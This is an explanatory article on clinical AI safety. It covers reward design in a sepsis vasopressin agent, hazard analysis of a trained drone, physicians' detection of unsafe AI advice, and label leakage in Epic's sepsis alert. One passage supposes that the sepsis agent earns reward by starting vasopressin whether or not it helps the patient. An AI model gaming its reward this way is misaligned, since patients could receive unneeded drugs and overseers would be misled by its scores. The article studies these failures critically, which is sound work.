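The Bottom Line, a website about critical care research, reviewed the study in detail under the title *OVISS*, the study's acronym. The agent lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for each hour of survival, plus other points for improvements such as lower lactate. Counting only death and survival time, it scored the same for a patient who left intensive care alive after 24 hours as for one who died after 44. The reviewer also objects that the training method let the agent choose, without penalty, actions that no doctor had taken in a given situation. The method for comparing expected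 rewards also gives little weight to cases where the agent and doctor disagreed, which are often the difficult ones. The reviewer still supports a real-world trial with a human checking the agent's decisions.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that the small hourly rewards can accumulate until they outweigh the penalty for death. They also find the comparison with simpler rules unfair. Kalimouttou and colleagues showed that their agent beat rules such as starting vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 mcg/kg/min. But guidelines mention starting at 0.25 to 0.5, so a rule with a threshold of 0.25 would have been a better test. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a much smaller effect, with a relative risk of death of 0.95 and a confidence interval that includes the possibility of no benefit. Murray and colleagues accept that better timing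 could produce a larger effect.

A hazard analysis would probably have revealed another problem. The guideword "commission" prompts analysts to ask what happens if a patient gets vasopressin without needing it. The reward, as The Bottom Line describes it, does not directly penalize unnecessary vasopressin. The agent also earns a point when the norepinephrine dose falls, and earlier trials showed that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine. The agent may therefore earn points for starting vasopressin whether or not it helps the patient, which could partly explain why it recommends the drug for 87% of patients.

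In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Researchers are developing new methods, including treatment policies based on language models, but results from patient records still don't establish how well a policy would work at the bedside. In November 2026, *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* warned that scores on a standard sepsis benchmark built from MIMIC-III "are not clinical evidence".

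### Looking for hazards in a trained drone

Researchers can let an agent fail in a simulator and see what happens. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to adapt STPA to agents that have already learned a policy. STPA normally starts from a diagram of who controls what. There is no such diagram for a neural network's decisions, so the researchers divided the agent's mission into phases and tested each separately.

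Their example is a small delivery drone that flies through a forest. Before training, they listed hazards such as coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. They trained the agent for 20 million time steps on the whole mission, then concentrated on how it avoided trees. They used the STPA categories to identify four unsafe control actions: the drone might fail to avoid a tree, swerve when there is none, react too late, or turn by the wrong amount. They varied the wind and the arrangement of trees to find out when these happen.

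| Wind speed (m/s) | Flights that got past a single tree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. The researchers blamed most failures on turns of the wrong size.

Even in calm air with one tree, where every flight succeeded, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree. The hazard list exposed this problem, which an evaluation that counted only completed flights would have missed. Yet Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training. This conclusion contradicts their own requirement, which the drone broke under the easiest conditions. The sample is also small. With 20 successes in 20 flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

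They scored how close the drone came to a tree with a penalty:

−5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25

Here d is the distance in metres. The penalty is −3 at 0.1 metres and −5 at contact. Beyond 0.25 metres the formula gives a positive number, so it presumably applies only below that distance. This penalty grows steadily as the danger increases, whereas a tiny change in dose or blood pressure can switch the sepsis agents' penalties on or off.

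The researchers then used their findings to retrain the drone. They added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles and trained it for another 3 million time steps at each wind level. They don't report whether the retrained drone kept its distance.

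## Physicians facing unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care ward

Both teams that modified the sepsis agents expected a doctor to make the final decision. In hazard analysis terms, the doctor is a control, who should notice and refuse any dangerous dose the program recommends. If doctors did this reliably, analysing the model beforehand would matter less.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this control at Imperial College London. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. They had a mannequin to examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the physician chose a fluid rate and a vasopressor dose for the next hour and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then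 showed a recommendation with four explanations, and the physician answered the same questions again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. This question distinguishes physicians who thought a dose was dangerous from those who only disagreed with it.

The researchers invented all the recommendations instead of using a real model, but told participants that the system had performed well on past records and that nobody had yet tested it prospectively. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one to establish some trust. This gave 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice.

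### How good a control the physicians were

| Physician's response | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
| Either of these | 92% | Between 36% and 65% |

The paper's abstract compares 92% with 29%, which exaggerates the difference because only the first figure includes requests for help. Without those requests, the comparison is 83% with 29%. Festor and colleagues don't give the figure for safe advice with requests for help included, but it must lie in the range shown in the table.

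The 92% figure also depends on the senior colleague rejecting the advice. They probably would, but senior physicians in the study stopped only 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves. In about six of the 76 trials, the physician neither stopped the unsafe advice nor asked for help.

Stopping 29% of safe advice could become a serious problem on a real ward, where dangerous advice should be much rarer than one recommendation in three. In Festor and colleagues' 2022 study, about 2% of the retrained AI Clinician's recommendations matched a dangerous scenario. If physicians behaved as they did in the simulation, out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so only one stop in 18 would prevent a dangerous dose. Physicians might also become less watchful if nearly all the advice they checked was safe.

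Junior physicians asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). As a result, they stopped or referred 94% of unsafe recommendations, about the same as the seniors' 91%. This suggests that a junior doctor may be an adequate check when a senior one is available to consult, which isn't always the case at night.

Each physician faced two unsafe trials, and in one of them the nurse made three scripted attempts to talk the physician out of stopping the advice. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and decided to let an unsafe recommendation through. With so few participants, the true rate of giving in could be as high as about 18%.

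### The errors were obvious by design

Festor and colleagues defined "unsafe" before the experiment as extreme underdosing or overdosing, following the 2022 study. One example was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient who already had high blood pressure and leaking heart valves. When they tested the cases on other doctors, 93% of the ratings matched the intended safe or unsafe labels. The experiment therefore measures how well physicians detect advice that most physicians would call unsafe. They acknowledge that their results may overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice in practice.

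Once experts have listed errors of this kind, a program can block them. The experiment therefore tested physicians only on the errors that a hazard analysis makes easiest to remove. It included no unlisted errors, such as a plausible but wrong dose from a model that mishandled a confounded variable. Physicians would be more valuable for catching those.

A yes-or-no question about stopping also misses smaller effects. Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of trials after seeing the advice. On average, fluid rates moved by 80 mL an hour after safe advice and 40 after unsafe advice. But vasopressor doses moved by 0.01 mcg/kg/min after safe advice and by 0.08 after unsafe advice, eight times as much. The researchers measured influence as

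(final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

which is 0 if the physician ignores the advice and 1 if the physician adopts it fully. Suppose a physician plans to give 0.10 and the screen recommends 0.60. An influence of 0.16 gives a final dose of 0.18. If the screen had recommended 0.15, the same influence would have given 0.108. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice, so the same modest pull may simply have moved doses further when the advice was extreme. A physician can refuse a dangerous dose and still end up closer to it. The physicians whose doses moved most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, which offers some protection.

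The simulation was in some ways easier than a real ward, because physicians had no time pressure and no other patients to attend to. But they could not watch how a patient responded to treatment, and they had to name exact doses, whereas intensive care doctors usually set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the drug.

### When better advice looks wrong

Festor and colleagues describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma". To be useful, a program must sometimes recommend something doctors wouldn't have chosen, but such a recommendation can look just like a mistake to them even when it is an improvement. The vasopressin agent would have given the drug to far more patients than doctors did, so it would often have looked wrong at the bedside, whether or not its rule was better.

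If physicians reject whatever looks unfamiliar, they keep good advice from patients as well as bad. Some of the safe recommendations the physicians stopped may have been reasonable alternatives. Before they saw any advice, they chose widely varying doses from identical information, so a recommendation that looked wrong to one might have looked normal to another.

Festor and colleagues say that clinicians will need to think critically about each recommendation. This sensible advice doesn't help a doctor recognise a superior treatment that nobody on the ward has tried. They also advise researchers to define unsafe decisions using legal documents or a panel of experts. But experts judge by current practice, so their list of unsafe decisions could forbid a real improvement. Such a list is safest when it's limited to doses with a known mechanism of harm. Trials on patients are a better way to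 test other unusual recommendations.

### Whether explanations help at the bedside

In theory, an explanation could help with the dilemma by giving the doctor a reason to check. The simulated system provided four kinds of explanation: how much higher its recommendation scored than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important variables, and the three past patients who had most influenced the recommendation.

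*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined whether physicians used the AI's explanations. It counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, for the 19 physicians whose gaze the eye-tracking glasses had recorded successfully. The screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, but almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations received 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also didn't look back at the chart or monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice.

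This is weak evidence that explanations don't help. The study was too small to detect a difference of that size, as Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The researchers did this to keep the experiment simple, but it meant that nothing in the explanations could show a physician which kind of advice it was. Physicians rated the explanations as useful, 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings didn't match how much they had looked at the explanations.

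*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that used real recommendations from the AI Clinician. Eighty-six intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor on a computer for 16 patients, the first four as practice. They saw either the patient's data alone or the data with one of three additions. The table shows how far the average prescription differed from the prescriptions of doctors who saw the same patient's data alone.

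| Addition | Difference in fluid (mL/hour) | Difference in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that other doctors had given similar patients | 70 | 0.04 |
| The AI Clinician's recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| The recommendation with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation significantly changed what doctors prescribed, but showing them other doctors' doses did not. Adding an explanation to the recommendation had no further effect, and doctors' opinions of the explanations didn't predict whether they followed the advice. Because sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer, the experiment shows that the advice influenced doctors' decisions but not whether it improved them.

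The type of explanation may be part of the reason. The explanation listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the average of the AI Clinician's group of similar patients. This showed doctors why the program had put the patient in that group, but not why the group should get the recommended dose. Several doctors said the listed variables made no physiological sense.

### Biased models with revealing heatmaps

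In a randomised trial, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a harder kind of error, with explanations that did contain a clue. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), they recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

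Clinicians saw the first two cases without a model's prediction and the next six with one. In three of those six, the model was deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients.

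| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without a model. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or may have prevented more than half of the loss. At least without heatmaps, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted diagnoses the patients didn't have.

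Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obviously misplaced heatmaps. Clinicians may have missed them partly because many weren't looking for bias. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants didn't know that a model could be systematically biased by patient demographics.

The biased models resemble the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective, because each had learned a misleading association with a patient characteristic. Doctors explained the asthma rule at a meeting where the pneumonia team was discussing what its models had learned, whereas the clinicians in the Michigan trial had a patient to diagnose. People may find a model's flaws more easily when that is their only task, which is an argument for looking for them before the model is used on the ward, as Jabbour also recommends.

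Experience only partly protects physicians against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The intensive care physicians did much better. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that an extreme dose is easier to recognize as wrong than a mammogram rating that is off by a category or two.

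### Weak advice that may have helped

Later evidence from sepsis is more encouraging. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used a real model whose estimated results on 6,928 past patients were better than those of the patients' doctors. But this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, and an evaluation that reported only the average would have hidden this.

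The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex cases each and showed them the model's advice on all but one. Physicians saw the advice in one of three forms. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

| Form of advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
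| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They also did better than unaided physicians, though this difference could be due to chance. Neither of the less prescriptive forms protected physicians from bad advice, though Sivaraman and colleagues had thought they might.

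Physicians copied some bad advice. They chose the exact treatment the model recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they hadn't seen the recommendation. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good advice. But when the advice was poor, they often picked a neighbouring treatment, such as the same vasopressor level with a different amount of fluid, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

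This kind of correction works only if the bad advice is close to good treatment. A confounded model might recommend a change in the wrong direction, such as more fluid for a patient who already has too much, and a small adjustment would not fix that.

### Trust felt and trust deserved

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. All rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% said that understanding a model's outputs increases their trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Three-quarters would trust it for a stable patient, but only 44% for a critically ill one. They also wanted tools that don't disrupt their work. Among those who had used AI, the most commonly named barriers were poor training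 and lack of trust.

In interviews with 11 clinicians, one emergency physician described the right attitude as "trust, but verify". Most wanted to choose when to see an alert, and seven preferred an alert with a fuller explanation and a link to the evidence. Yet eight preferred a version that didn't mention AI, partly because they were tired of the term. That fits poorly with the demand for transparency, although the versions also differed in other ways. The study used mock alerts, so it shows what clinicians think they would trust, not how they would behave.

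These answers describe how much people trust a model. Whether the model deserves that trust depends on how often it is right, and in which cases. Explanations can increase people's trust without making the model more deserving of it. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reports that 97 clinicians rated heatmap explanations highly for trust. In another study it covers, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% accuracy with a model's predictions, but adding a heatmap brought no significant further gain (88.5%).

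Researchers can compare the two kinds of trust by counting how often people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues did this with 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). The physicians answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

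| Situation | No citation seemed to support the model | At least one citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the model's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Checking the citations was a good strategy overall, because the model was right much more often when the citations seemed to support its answer. But in 23 cases, the physician had been right and the model was wrong, with citations that seemed to support it. Checking the citations misled the physician in 15 of these cases. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to judge its citations supportive.

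A hospital could count the same two things among its own staff before it introduced a model. It would need cases with known right answers, which exist for many diagnoses but not for sepsis doses. For sepsis doses, it would have to rely on expert ratings, as Sivaraman and colleagues did, and the experts might mark a treatment as a mistake even if it was better than current practice.

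## The Epic sepsis alert and the timing of its variables

Unlike the pneumonia networks and the sepsis dosing agents, a sepsis alert from Epic Systems went into use in hospitals. Epic makes the patient record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. Hundreds of hospitals switched the alert on before anyone independent of Epic had published a test of it.

Epic's software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, typically updates it every 15 or 20 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. The alert doesn't recommend treatment. Sepsis starts with vague symptoms, and patients do better when treatment starts early, so the alert is most useful if it arrives before a doctor has thought of sepsis.

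### What Epic put into version 1

Epic developed version 1 from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists its inputs as demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic chose its variables by their predictive value, much as Breiman would have chosen a model. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the company had studied hundreds of possible variables. It kept 50, including medication orders.

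In developing the model, Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the alert at Michigan, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained the model to find the cases that clinicians noticed, when they noticed them, even though clinicians miss some cases.

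By 2021 the alert had 170 customers, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that the Food and Drug Administration did not have to review the alert before customers used it.

Bennett and colleagues, who included an Epic employee, had found an early sign of a timing problem when they tested the score on 8,206 stays in five Colorado hospitals. Its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But it reached the threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. Epic later cited this study to defend the alert, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021).

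### Two tests in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong, Singh and others at the University of Michigan, reported the first well-known independent test of the alert. They checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients, over 38,455 hospital stays, against whether each stay met a definition of sepsis based partly on public health criteria. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

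At a threshold of 6, the model flagged patients in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays and the model missed 1,709 of them, so its sensitivity was 33%. Of the flagged patients, 843 had sepsis, about one in eight. Of those 843, 183 had not received antibiotics on time. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose antibiotics were late.

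Epic objected that the threshold was too low and that the researchers had ignored the adjustments hospitals make before using the alert. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and an AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

A second Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), studied when the model's good predictions occurred. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* covered 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers scored the model three times, counting fewer predictions each time.

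| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had begun to act, the model was no better than guessing.

### How a late variable can produce a good score

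Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose a hospital's threshold is 6 and a patient's log odds of sepsis are −3.5 in the early afternoon, a risk of 3%. An antibiotic order adds 1 to the log odds, which raises the risk to 8%, above the threshold.

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The patient develops a fever | 3 |
| 15:00 | A doctor suspects infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics | 3 |
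| 15:15 | The software includes the antibiotic order in its next calculation and alerts the staff | 8 |
| 16:00 | A blood test shows organ failure, so the patient now meets the criteria for sepsis | 8 |

A researcher who counts every prediction before 16:00 will record this alert as correct and 45 minutes early, although the doctor received it 15 minutes late. The patient's body did not change as the score went from 3 to 8. This timing is realistic, since the median antibiotic order in Michigan came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria.

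Such a variable can carry a model almost by itself. In Michigan, 76% of patients with sepsis had an antibiotic order as part of their treatment. Suppose that 20% of other patients also get antibiotics, and that a "model" consists of one question, whether there is an order. For a yes-or-no model, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

(0.76 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.78

Before the order exists, the answer is "no" for everyone and the AUC is 0.5.

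Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage, because information about the outcome leaks into the inputs. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspects some of the data encode, "perhaps unintentionally", clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

But leakage probably explains only part of the drop. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model, because the record contains less. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model's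 drop measures the effect of predicting earlier, that effect accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost.

The researchers used each patient's highest score, which may also have lowered the AUC. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, and the first order usually came sooner, whereas other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the researchers counted the whole stay for patients without sepsis, those patients had many more chances to get a high score by luck. That could push an AUC below 0.5 even if the model's individual predictions were slightly informative.

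### Asking about "late" before training

The studies of this alert don't describe anyone applying SHARD to it. What follows is a reconstruction, made with hindsight.

The analysts would first consider an alert that reaches the doctor after treatment has begun. They would work backwards to the causes by asking what has to happen before each input is available. A nurse can take a blood pressure reading on a routine round, but a doctor orders antibiotics only after suspecting an infection. Any alert that depends on the antibiotic order will therefore come too late to tell the doctor anything new.

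The "omission" case is worse. If the doctor does not suspect an infection, they place no order, and the missing order keeps the score low. The model is then least likely to flag patients whose sepsis staff have overlooked, even though the alert is meant for those patients.

Both problems have fairly simple controls. Developers can leave out variables that record a clinician's decision, or they can keep them and test the model only on scores from before the first order. The test requires only the time stamps in the records. A team could still have taken the guideword "late" to mean only a slow laboratory. The guideword helps only if someone on the team knows why doctors order tests and treatments, which is a reason to include a nurse or a doctor.

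Barey's account, the outside validations, and Epic's replies to its critics don't mention a hazard analysis by the company. Epic may have one that it has not published, or that it shares only with hospitals.

Being able to read the model would not have helped much. Epic told MedCity News that administrators can see version 1's full formula and inputs. In the pneumonia case, doctors noticed the asthma rule because it pointed the wrong way, the result of confounding by treatment. A positive weight on antibiotics, by contrast, looks sensible, since people who get antibiotics do have more infections. The error is in when the value arrives, which a list of weights doesn't show.

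A late alert may still be useful. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care with the early warning system, which alerted physicians and pharmacists. Patients whose alert was visible got antibiotics significantly faster, by almost an hour according to Barey, and patients treated early spent more days alive and out of hospital. The alert may have shortened the time between a doctor's suspicion and the first dose, which a study of prediction can't measure. The trial covered a single emergency department and ended early, which tends to exaggerate benefits.

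Results in two Houston emergency departments were much less encouraging. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 encounters and found a median warning time of zero minutes. Within a six-hour window, the alert's sensitivity was 15%. (They also describe version 1's outcome differently, saying that Epic classified cases by lactate values. Those too exist only if someone has ordered the test.)

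### Version 2

Epic released a second version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), though a company spokesperson gave the month as August in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review). The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each one corrects the errors of those before it. Such a model is harder to read than a list of weights. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

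Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition that did not exist when the company developed version 1. A patient meets it by having a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score for organ failure. Researchers working from records usually count an infection as suspected if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the systems fairly, they found the score in each at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

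| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | AUC | Positive predictive value | AUC before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 0.90 |

Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse on every measure in every health system. Epic had changed the algorithm, the outcome and where the model was trained at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

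The systems differ so much that one hospital can't use another's threshold. Michigan would catch far fewer cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. Because sepsis is rare, most alerts can be wrong even when the AUC is high. Of 1,000 encounters at MetroHealth, about 18 involved sepsis. The model caught 11 of these and also flagged about 39 other patients. Oregon had a lower AUC but more sepsis, about 64 cases in 1,000, so a larger share of its alerts were correct.

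The number of alerts remains a problem. If staff responded every time the score crossed the threshold, they would answer 21 to 35 alerts for each patient they found who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The tests also leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

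More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 on version 2.

### Whether version 2 works before treatment

Version 2's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture (last column of the table). Version 1's had fallen by 0.15 in Kamran and colleagues' version of this test. This is good evidence that version 2 depends much less on doctors' suspicions, although warning times shrank at some sites. In Oregon, the median for the cases it caught fell from 10.3 hours to 3.4.

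Dutta and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. They ran a retrained version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, so no alert could influence the staff. With Sepsis-3 as the outcome, the AUC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. But in this study Sepsis-3 begins at the culture or the antibiotics, so nearly all the later scores had already been excluded, and removing the rest could hardly have changed the AUC.

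The first lactate order is a more informative cutoff because the lactate test is not used to define Sepsis-3. Counting only scores from before that order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. This is a large fall, though it may not all be due to leakage, yet the researchers report "no significant degradation" in their discussion. A measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the cutoff also changed the mix of patients.

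Version 2 still uses medication administration and procedures as inputs. Epic gives the full details of the model's development only to customers, so outsiders can't check which inputs record a clinician's decision. Neither study measured whether version 2 improved patient outcomes.

### One score per patient or one per alert

Most of these tests count each patient once, using the patient's highest score, but doctors on a ward see alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 both by patient and by individual prediction, on 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston.

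| Method | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score for each patient | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Every hour's prediction for the next eight hours | 0.62 | 4% |

The second method gave 24 false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it uses only the eight hours before onset, which leaves out any earlier false alarms. Most patients without sepsis left within hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alert for them.

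Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it goes off, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. But muting after an early false alarm can silence a later correct one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53.

These hospitals used version 2 without local training, which may have lowered its performance. Tuttle and colleagues' hourly method is also stricter than others. They calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so the model could not score higher just by predicting more sepsis in the first hours, when it is more common. Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions over the same eight-hour horizon, and got an AUC of 0.84.

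The choice of patients affects the AUC as much as the choice of method does. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily tell most of those people from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Differences in patients may also help explain why the AUC varied across Wong and colleagues' four systems, because the two with the highest AUCs had the shortest typical stays.

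### The outcome is a variable too

Developers tend to examine a model's inputs but accept the definition of its outcome without question. Dutta and colleagues show how much that definition matters by comparing the same scores for the same patients against three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Onset | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 |
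| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | Signs of inflammation with organ failure | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | Culture, antibiotics and organ failure | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The first row has more than twice as many cases as the second. A hospital could raise the AUC by changing the definition of sepsis, without changing the model. SEP-1 gives the highest AUC even though the hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3. But SEP-1 also has the fewest cases, so more of the alerts are false under it. At the thresholds the researchers considered best balanced, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3 and 6.8% under SEP-1.

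The guidewords apply to outcomes as well as inputs. "Incorrect" applies to the billing codes that version 1 used as its outcome, because hospitals and departments bill differently. Wong told MedCity News that Epic had essentially trained that version to identify patients who would be billed for sepsis.

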